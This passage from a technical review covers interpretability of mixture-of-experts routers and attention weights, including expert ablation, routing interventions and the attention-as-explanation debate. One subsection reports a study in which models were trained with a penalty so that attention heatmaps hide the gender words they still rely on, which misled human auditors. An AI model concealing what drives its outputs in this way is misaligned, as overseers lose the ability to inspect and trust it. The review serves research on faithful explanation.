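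They compared five routing structures. One picked 12 experts at once. Another picked four, added their output to the token's vector, and routed the result again, for three rounds in total. The other three varied the number of rounds, the size of the output, or how each round computed the token's 64 numbers. With three seeds each, all 15 runs had perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. An equivalence test showed that the differences between structures were reliably smaller than a chosen margin of about one point of perplexity, though some were still statistically detectable.

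All five structures learn their routing, so their equivalence doesn't show that learned weights are dispensable. Other runs in the paper bear on that question:

| Routing | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Cosine router with about as many parameters as the linear one | 33.14 |
| Five cosine structures | 33.93–34.72 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
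| Random centroids, never trained | 35.03 |
| Hash | 36.04 |

A hash is a fixed formula that assigns experts without learning. The hash in this experiment used the token's position, so identical words could go to different experts. Random and hashed routing both did worse than an ordinary network with no experts and the same computation per token, though Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the losses as graceful. Experts therefore helped here only with learned routing, although the random, hashed and linear versions were each run with one seed.

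The paper also shows how much the answer can depend on whether routing is replaced before or after training. Making every round of the trained three-round model reuse the first round's routing raised perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26, so that model relied on re-routing. But a model trained with a single round from the start reached 33.93, so a model could be trained just as well without re-routing.

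Experts trained with different seeds did promote some of the same words. For each expert, the researchers listed the 20 words whose probability it raised most, then looked for the most similar list in a run with another seed. The average overlap was 0.15 in the single-round model, which corresponds to about five shared words. The best match among 1,024 random lists would overlap by about 0.03, so the learned overlap is about five times the random level. The researchers report roughly 500 times because their baseline of 0.0003 is the overlap of one random pair of lists. The smaller factor is still evidence that training repeatedly finds some of the same word groups.

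### Routers that are easier to read

Cosine routing is also attractive because its choices are easy to explain. The router picks an expert because the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the expert's reference vector. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) calls these reference vectors semantic anchors. But they start as random perpendicular vectors, and training moves them, so nobody has assigned them a meaning.

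In one example sentence, "film" went to an expert whose most typical words included "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95. However, "positive" went mostly to an expert whose typical words were "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and the rest of its weight went to an expert for the names of months. The similarity score explains how the weights for both words were calculated, but not what "positive" has in common with its two experts.

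Matched models with cosine and linear routers, trained with three seeds each, had similarly coherent experts, scoring 0.362 and 0.361 on the paper's external measure of how related an expert's top tokens were. Three language models judged the experts' tokens and classed 44–54% of the experts as syntactic, meaning that they handled tokens such as punctuation, suffixes and function words. The training recipe seems to have mattered more for specialization than the type of router.

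To find out whether such experts do what their words suggest, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocked the router from choosing them. They labeled the experts by the words whose probability each one raised, and tested prompts on the matching subject:

| Blocked expert | Change in the probability of matching words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
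| Geography | −23.2% |
| Cardinal numbers | About 0 |
| Discourse words, such as "Moreover" | −0.4% |

Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts process any one token, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. A better control would block other experts that were running on the same prompts.

The results for numbers and discourse words have a similar explanation, since the router rarely chose those experts for the test prompts. Their labels describe what they would add to the output if they ran. Only about 15% of the model's experts had a single clear subject, even though each expert reads and writes along just one direction. Experts in large models are far more complex. The researchers could also steer a model with a linear router through its experts, so such effects are not unique to cosine routing.

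Even the successful removals left most of the behavior intact. Without the time expert, the matching words kept about two thirds of their probability, and also blocking 99 neighboring experts made no further difference. Other parts of the model must therefore have supplied the remaining probability.

### Assigning the meaning in advance

Developers can instead decide what a component is for before training. DEMix (2021) has one expert per domain, such as news or legal text, and sends each training document to the expert for its domain. For a new document without a label, the model can use the text so far to estimate the probability of each domain, and use those probabilities as gating weights. These weights have a defined meaning because the developers chose the domains and the rule for computing the weights.

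FlexOlmo (2025) uses a similar idea to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization trains its own expert alongside a frozen public model, and the developers then combine the experts. An organization can later have its expert removed.

Gradient routing, a 2024 method, controls what each part of a network can learn. In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. Gradient routing masks some of these updates according to the example's label, so that legal documents, for example, might update only one block. The masks aren't gating weights, because they don't set how much a component contributes to an output. But they can give a component an intended role, which developers can test by removing the component.

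Assigned labels establish which examples trained a component, but not that the component holds everything the model learned from them. In DEMix, all domains share the attention layers, so those layers can learn legal phrases too. A news article that quotes a contract can also teach the news expert some law. FlexOlmo freezes the shared parts while an organization trains its expert, so they can't learn from that organization's data, although the public data may already contain similar text. With gradient routing, any legal document that lacks the legal label can update the rest of the network.

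Removing the component and measuring performance on its domain shows only part of what the model learned from that domain, so the result needs a comparison with a model that never saw the domain. Suppose the average loss on legal text is 2.0 for the full model, 2.6 without the legal expert, and 3.0 for a similar model trained without any legal text. Training on legal text lowered the loss by 1.0, but removing the expert undid only 0.6 of that. The remaining 0.4 must come from what other parts of the model learned.

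Even a loss of 3.0 after removing the expert wouldn't prove that the legal knowledge was gone, because other parts of the model might hold it in a form that the model can't use without the expert. Researchers can check by briefly training this model and the one that never saw legal text on a few legal documents. If the model with the missing expert improves much faster, its other parts held some of the knowledge.

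## Test attention weights against the predictions they are said to explain

Suppose again that a classifier labels a film review negative and gives "dull" an attention weight of 0.6. The claim that "dull" produced the label is about a single computation, so experimenters can test it by changing the weight or removing the word. They want to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what produced the output. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks convincing to people, and "dull" is a plausible reason for a negative label even if the model did not rely on the word.

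The main dispute about attention, in 2019 and 2020, was mostly about recurrent networks, which Transformers have since largely replaced. The usual model was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. One attention layer averaged the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. This model is easier to test than a Transformer because it has only one attention weight per word. But as in the 2014 translator, each hidden state also carries information about other words, so a weight on the hidden state for "dull" isn't necessarily a weight on the word itself.

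### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was how much the prediction changed when they left the word out.

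They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same words. If $C$ pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Four words form six pairs. If attention and the gradient rank the words in the same order in five of those pairs, tau is 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

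These are the average correlations between attention and gradients. Ranges cover the two possible labels:

| Task | LSTM | Model that processes each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.84 |

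The second model also has an attention layer, but it encodes each word separately before that layer. Its much higher correlations suggest that the main problem is the LSTM's mixing of information across words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't the ground truth either. Tau also counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in a long text where neither word matters and their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, but those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

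The choice of measure still seems to matter a lot. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more than tau does on the few words with large values. For an ordinary LSTM, they found correlations of 0.71 on SST and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. They trained their own models, so the measure may not account for the whole difference. But a reader of a heatmap looks only at the most highlighted words, and attention may identify those better than the low tau values suggest.

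### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights by hand, keeping the hidden states as they were. They measured the effect by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|$$

If the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

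In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median distance between the model's original and new outputs. This median was often close to zero, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights with almost no overlap with the originals.

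Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review whose writer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theater and ends by calling the film a waste of time. An LSTM scored the review 0.01, which means clearly negative, and its attention highlighted "waste". They then substituted adversarial weights, chosen to differ from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same. These highlighted "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

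There were exceptions. When a hospital record led the model to predict diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in such records are nearly decisive.

### Weights that a trained model produces

A reply soon followed from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that no model had produced the adversarial weights. An attention layer learns together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from it and searched separately for each text. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, so there are many ways to combine 179 hidden states into the same score. (Attention heads in Transformers have a similar freedom in long texts.)

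Their second objection, under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", is that the actual weights may still be one explanation of a prediction even if other weights would also have given it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs for six of the original tasks. In the first, they trained models whose attention was always uniform. On AG News, a collection of news articles, replacing learned attention with uniform attention lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later tests, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it.

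As with routers, however, a trained model can rely on learned weights that another model would not need. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) imposed uniform attention weights on trained LSTMs. On 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score fell by 10 or 35 points out of 100, depending on the type of attention, whereas training with uniform weights from the start had lowered the score of Wiegreffe and Pinter's model by less than one point.

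For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary when only the seed changes. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients' records is less impressive.

The third test used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. Instead of learning its own attention, this model received fixed weights for each text. These are its F1 scores:

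| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights were better guides than the weights the simpler model learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful. The result is weaker evidence that they reflect how the LSTM makes its predictions, because the LSTM computes them after processing the whole text and they could also contain hints about the label.

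The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection that no model had produced the misleading weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM, $a$, to match the predictions of the first, $b$, while using different weights:

$$L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

KL measures how much the two sets of attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. On IMDb, one model trained this way reached an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original model's 0.902, with clearly different weights. But for the same change in predictions, its weights couldn't move as far from the originals as the text-by-text search had suggested. SST was again an exception, because its weights could change almost freely.

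Except on the anemia task, the adversarial weights were poor guides for the simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that normal training learns something about the words that an adversary can't easily replace. The weights could also have been poor guides because an LSTM's hidden state contains information about nearby words. An adversarial LSTM could put its weight on the word after "dull" and still use information about "dull". The simpler model would then get a useless word, even though the adversary used that position.

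### Removing the highest weights

If attention ranks words by importance, removing the top few should change the decision. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this on classifiers with five or ten possible labels. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again.

Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the label stayed the same. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, so removing one can leave the label unchanged even if that sentence was important.

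They therefore removed weights one at a time until the label changed, and compared orders of removal. A good order should need few removals. In all 16 models with recurrent or convolutional encoders (convolutional ones mix only neighboring words), the attention order did worse than an order based on gradients. In each model, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This agrees with the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found when the model didn't mix words.

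### Why shuffling can have so little effect

Mohankumar and colleagues traced the problem to hidden states that are too similar. Suppose two hidden states contain the numbers 5.0 and 5.2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their weighted average is 5.02, and swapping the weights changes it only to 5.18. If the numbers were 5 and −5, the same swap would change the average from 4 to −4.

They measured similarity as the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. For LSTMs, this ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. After they added a training term that pushed the hidden states apart, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions much more, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%.

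People also preferred the new model's heatmaps for 72% of the Yelp reviews. This preference is evidence of plausibility, while the greater effect of shuffling is relevant to faithfulness.

Tutek and Šnajder looked at what the similar hidden states contain. Since the weights sum to one and the final layer is linear before it converts scores to probabilities,

$$W\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big)+b=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(Wh_i+b)$$

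Each hidden state $h_i$ therefore has its own prediction, and attention averages these predictions. In the ordinary LSTM, even neutral words often had nearly the same prediction as the whole text. This probably explains the review with "waste" and "was". If the hidden states of both words already give the same prediction as the whole review, moving the weight from one to the other doesn't change the prediction.

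To reduce this mixing, they trained LSTMs to keep each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On AG News, shuffling the weights then lowered the F1 score by 14.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary model. With unshuffled weights, the new training lowered the score by only 0.9 points. They warn that this training makes attention more faithful but not reliable enough to trust in every case. Stacking more LSTM layers also made the ordinary model less sensitive to shuffling. On SST, shuffling lowered the score by 5.0 points with one layer and by 0.7 with three.

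### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer can also make attention misleading on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model needed, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen words. The penalty is zero when they get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. They tried it on LSTMs and on the Transformer BERT:

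| Model and task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention to the words) | With the penalty: accuracy (attention to the words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| LSTM, gender of a person in a biography | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (almost 0) |
| LSTM, sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
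| BERT, same sentiment task | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (almost 0) |

The chosen words were gender indicators in the first task and the review itself in the last. The penalized models must have kept using them in nearly every case, since they could not have reached those accuracies otherwise. Only the LSTM on the sentiment task lost much of its accuracy.

The LSTM could use a word while giving it little attention, by copying the word's information into neighboring hidden states. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention to gender words to zero, the LSTM still identified over 99% of genders correctly. A model without an encoder couldn't copy information this way. Instead, it learned much longer vectors for those words, which offset their small weights.

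The penalized model's heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps for the physician-or-surgeon task and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions but none of the penalized model's. Nobody knows the true percentages, and leaving out the gender words lowered accuracy by only about three points, but zero is certainly too low for the penalized model. The students rated the misleading heatmaps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, 2.67 compared with 3.00 out of 4.

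Nothing here suggests that ordinary training hides words like this. But an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell how the developer trained the model.

Attention may deserve more trust in tasks with two texts, such as translation. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the weights were essential to explaining models in such tasks. When Pruthi and colleagues made attention uniform in an English–German translator, its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 18.5. With their penalty, the translator still scored 23.7, although its attention to the matching English words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%. Translation quality therefore depended on attention, but the weights did not have to indicate which words matched.

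### Disagreements about facts and about words

The two sides agreed on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and confirmed that an LSTM can make similar predictions with quite different weights. The two sides disagreed about how different a trained model's weights could be, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support a smaller difference than the text-by-text search did, at least outside SST. How well attention matches other measures of importance is also a factual question, but the answer depends on whether the whole ranking matters or just the top words.

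The remaining disagreement was mainly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted attention to identify the words responsible for a prediction, so they objected that other weights would give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that objection for this strict meaning, but noted that some researchers want only a plausible account, which the existence of another account does not rule out. In that case people should judge the heatmaps, but neither study included such a test.

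Researchers who aim for faithfulness sometimes define it in terms of plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder, for example, call a set of weights faithful if it favors the words a human reader would consider relevant. By that definition, a heatmap that correctly showed a model relying on punctuation would be unfaithful. To find out whether a model uses gender, a researcher needs weights that reflect what the model actually relies on. Plausibility isn't enough, since the misleading heatmaps in the physician-or-surgeon study were plausible too.

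### Combining hundreds of weights

A Transformer has a separate attention weight for every head in every layer, so an analyst must also choose which weights to use. The small language model Llama-3.2-1B has 512 weights from one position to another. Averaging them gives one number but treats all heads as equally important and ignores indirect routes through other positions.

Attention rollout, a method from 2020, includes the indirect routes. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already there, so rollout assumes that half of the information at a position stays put. If $A_l$ is the matrix of average weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, rollout multiplies the layers together:

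$$R=\left(\tfrac12A_L+\tfrac12I\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac12A_1+\tfrac12I\right)$$

Suppose position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.8 in layer 1, and position 3 attends to position 2 with weight 0.6 in layer 2. Rollout halves each weight, so this route adds $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ to position 1's score for position 3, even if position 3 never attends to position 1 directly. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and rollout ignores the feed-forward blocks and the value vectors.

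A simple way to include the value vectors is to use the length of $\alpha_j v_j$, the weight times the value vector, which would have exposed the long vectors in the model trained to hide gender words. But a long vector may point in a direction that the prediction ignores. Gradient-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying $\alpha_j v_j$ by $g$, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the head's output. If $g$ is (2, 0), the three measures can each pick a different token:

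| Token | Weight | Value vector | Length of weight × value | Gradient-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.7** | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 4) | **0.80** | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | (3, 0) | 0.30 | **0.60** |

For a single attention layer, the last column equals the weight times the prediction's gradient with respect to that weight. When Serrano and Smith removed weights in order of this product, the label often changed slightly sooner than when they used gradients alone. The product is exact only for small changes, so it may still be wrong about the effect of removing a token entirely.

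### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently repeated some of these tests on models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to improve the predictions of four older or smaller models by increasing their attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They raised these tokens' scores by up to 2 in every head. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential in the softmax by 7.4, but because the weights must sum to one, the average weight on these tokens rose by only 16–24%.

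GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no reliable improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from two seeds, and adding only 0.1 hurt it most. The researchers checked the shift in attention only between tokens five positions apart, so attention may not have changed much at longer distances. The experiment is decent evidence that more average attention to these tokens doesn't by itself help, but it provides little evidence about individual heads.

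Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models retrieve facts less well when their average attention falls more steeply with distance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three others in 84% of trials, and Llama-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. Llama's attention had fallen more steeply, so its worse retrieval is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. Better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved facts more accurately at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between competing facts also changed.

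In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested explanations for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They randomly blanked out tokens, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, and measured how much the output changed. Earlier versions of this test were unfair because methods with higher average scores affected more tokens. On IMDb reviews, random scores selected 80 words on average and attention selected 17. Huang and Chan therefore raised each method's scores to a power chosen to make the expected number of tokens the same for every method.

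With that correction, last-layer attention was no better overall than random scores at finding tokens whose removal changed the output. The averages over five datasets were 0.768 for attention and 0.779 for random scores in one model, and 0.507 and 0.499 in the other. Attention did better than random scores when the test kept the high-scoring tokens and blanked out the rest, with 0.493 and 0.461 compared with 0.427 and 0.365. On that test, it was about as good as gradient-based methods.

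The paper's own gradient-weighted method, Grad-ELLM, had the best averages on the removal test, at 0.919 and 0.520. In the first model, however, that lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, raw attention averaged 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random scores 0.50. The test therefore doesn't show that correcting attention with gradients makes it more faithful in general. It also covers raw attention from the last layer only.

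The BoolQ results also show a problem with the test. A result of 1 means as much change as blanking out the whole text, but in that model even random scores produced 1.89. Partly blanked texts seem to have changed the model's output more than no text at all. *Attention is not Explanation* had raised a similar difficulty with weights instead of texts, since the attention layer might never produce the paper's adversarial weights.

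*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those changes. Blanking out half the vectors in a film review would usually fail the second condition. Replacing "dull" with "long" is a fairer test because it leaves an ordinary sentence, but "long" may also imply some criticism, so it is better to try several replacements.

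## Change the routing and measure what happens

Replacing all of a router's weights shows whether a model depends on its learned routing as a whole. Testing a claim about expert 12 requires a narrower intervention, in Pearl's sense, such as removing that expert for one token and running everything else as usual.

Researchers mainly use four such interventions, and each needs its own control:

| Intervention | What stays fixed | Control | What an effect supports |
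|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an expert | The input and all parameters | Remove another expert that was running on the same token, with a similar weight or output size | The model needed this expert here |
| Force an expert in | The input, all parameters and the other experts' scores | Force in a random expert, one that runs equally often, and one with equally large outputs | This expert can push the output in some direction |
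| Swap routes between inputs | The input and all parameters | A random change of the same size, and a route from an unrelated input | The route affects the output |
| Sample other routes of equal cost | The input, all parameters and the number of experts | The ranking expected by chance | The router picked a better or worse set than it could have |

The conclusion from swapping routes can depend on the control. *RouteVerify* (2026) studied models that judge whether a step of reasoning is correct, and replaced the routing for one step with the routing from another. This shifted the judgment in all nine models by more than the size of the change could explain. But in eight of them, routes from other problems, matched for error type and the position of the first error, shifted it even more. The routing affected the judgment, but the swap doesn't show that the routing carried information about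 whether the step was correct.

### Four ways to remove an expert

Take the components A, B and C again, with softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and outputs of 10, 4 and −2. If the router runs the top two and keeps these weights, the output is 7.6. Removing A can then mean four different things:

| Method | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing: drop A's term and change nothing else | B 0.24 | 1.0 |
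| Renormalization: drop A's term and rescale the rest to sum to one | B 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Re-routing: exclude A before the softmax and pick two experts again | B 0.73, C 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Unnormalized re-routing: let C take A's place, but keep the original weights | B 0.24, C 0.09 | 0.8 |

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods in five models, disabling the same half of each layer's experts every time. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 with freezing and to 258,621.64 with renormalization. Since the same experts were available in both runs, the difference comes from how each method handled the remaining weights. This model's weights summed to less than one during training, so rescaling them to sum to one makes the experts' combined output much larger than it ever was in training.

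In other models, whose weights sum to one in training, unnormalized re-routing did the most damage because it made the experts' output too small. The training rule correctly predicted the worst method for all five models.

Removing one expert should cause much smaller differences than removing half of them. Freezing is usually the best choice for a claim about one expert, because the layer's output then changes by exactly that expert's weighted contribution. Re-routing combines the effect of removing one expert with the effect of adding another.

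### Whether usage predicts the effect of removal

People often assume that heavily used experts are important. Developers rely on this assumption when they prune a model by permanently deleting experts to save memory. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether usage statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed from a single token's computation.

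They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each expert, they calculated four statistics on Wikipedia text: how often it runs, the average size of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average gating weight when it runs. They tested each statistic in five layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations.

For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the experts that were running by the statistic, removed the highest-ranked one by freezing, and recorded the increase in the model's loss on the next token. They then restored it and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If $D$ is the first increase minus the second, the effect size is

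$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{standard deviation of } D}$$

A useful statistic should give a clearly positive $d$. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 58% of positions, compared with 50% for a useless statistic.

The 60 values ran from −0.131 to 0.222. With 20 tests per model, a few will look significant by chance, so Engmann and colleagues required both a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values. No combination met both conditions. The closest was the variation in activations in Qwen's last layer, with a $d$ of 0.222 and a t-test p-value of 0.002, but its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036.

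As a control, they ranked the running experts by their gating weights on the token itself. This gave a $d$ of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013) and no effect that passed the corrected threshold in the other 14 layers tested. They argue that the last-layer result shows the test could detect a real signal with 200 positions.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the control's effect is hardly larger than the 0.222 they rejected. Its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so the rule that excluded the Qwen result would also exclude the control result.

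The sample is also small for effects of this size. Each confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side, and a true effect of 0.2 would pass the t-test threshold only about 40% of the time. If none of the statistics had predictive value, about half of the 60 values should be positive, but 44 are, including 14 of the 15 for the average size of activations. The 60 tests may not be independent, so this count is only suggestive. The audit is good evidence that none of the four statistics is a strong guide to which expert matters for a given token, but some may be weak guides.

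Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly refute pruning by usage. They compared only experts that were already running on the same token, whereas pruning removes an expert from every token. Suppose two experts each lower the loss by 0.01 whenever they run, but one runs on 10% of tokens and the other on 1%. Usage doesn't show which matters more when both run, but deleting the first would raise the overall loss ten times as much. This may be why *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that usage and average router scores worked well as measures of importance for pruning whole models.

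Usage can still understate the importance of an expert that rarely runs but contributes a lot when it does. *REAP the Experts* (2025) therefore scores each expert by the size of its weighted output, averaged over only the tokens it processes.

### What redundancy does to the inference

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest weight. The model runs eight experts per token. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, 15, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which lowers the probability by 35%.

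Even in layer 15, the median increase in loss after removing seven experts was below 0.02, but at 5% of positions the loss rose by more than 2.6. An average over random tokens can therefore hide an expert that is essential for a few of them.

When nearly any expert can be removed from a layer without harm, a successful removal is weak evidence about the statistic used to choose the expert. If developers delete the least-used experts from such a layer and the model still works, they might have got the same result by choosing at random. Engmann and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the success of pruning.

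"Redundancy" can mean either that the remaining experts supply the same information as the missing ones or that the layer contributes little at that position, though. Removing one expert changed the layer's output about 41 times as much in OLMoE's last layer as in its first, so the early layers probably tolerate removal partly because they contribute little.

Redundancy also makes an expert's importance depend on which others remain. If two experts are near copies, removing either is harmless, but removing both may not be. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, therefore choose the experts to keep as a set, based on how well the set reproduces the layer's original output. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method beat the best competing one by up to 15 percentage points, although part of that gain came from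 adjusting the remaining experts' parameters afterwards.

A few experts are essential. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts from the same layers left perplexity at 8.70. The three experts create an extremely large hidden state at the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. Without them the sink disappears, and the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. So an expert can be indispensable for reasons unrelated to subject matter.

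Su and colleagues also found two such experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in layers 3 and 4. The audit tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of that model, so it could not have found them.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

The opposite experiment forces an expert to run where the router would not have chosen it. Ye and colleagues, who followed colon tokens through a Qwen3 model, argue that researchers should study the path, which is the sequence of top experts a token passes through from layer to layer. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through nine middle layers tended to share a meaning, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

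Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether a path can change the output. They built each path by running example tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recording the most common top expert in each layer. They then added a constant, usually 8, to that expert's router score while the model generated text. This put the expert in the selected set, and the router still picked the other seven.

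They first forced a colon in Python code, after which the model normally writes a type such as "float", onto the path used for colons in clock times. The share of digits among the output's characters rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 when the colon was forced onto a path of random experts. The paper reports this as 44 times the random path's share, but the random path itself suppressed digits, and the increase over ordinary output is about ninefold. Most of the results were strings such as "188108824081" rather than clock times, so the path seems to have led the model to write digits more than to write times specifically.

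The second experiment used a path built from Chinese words about religion. On 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", this path made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as they were with a random path. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model wasn't just repeating the words used to define the path. Other experts that matched the religion experts in how often they run, or in the size of their outputs, did not reproduce the effect.

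But the probability of a religion word was still only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. The text figures come mainly from a similar path for money, which raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold but left their share of the text at about 1%.

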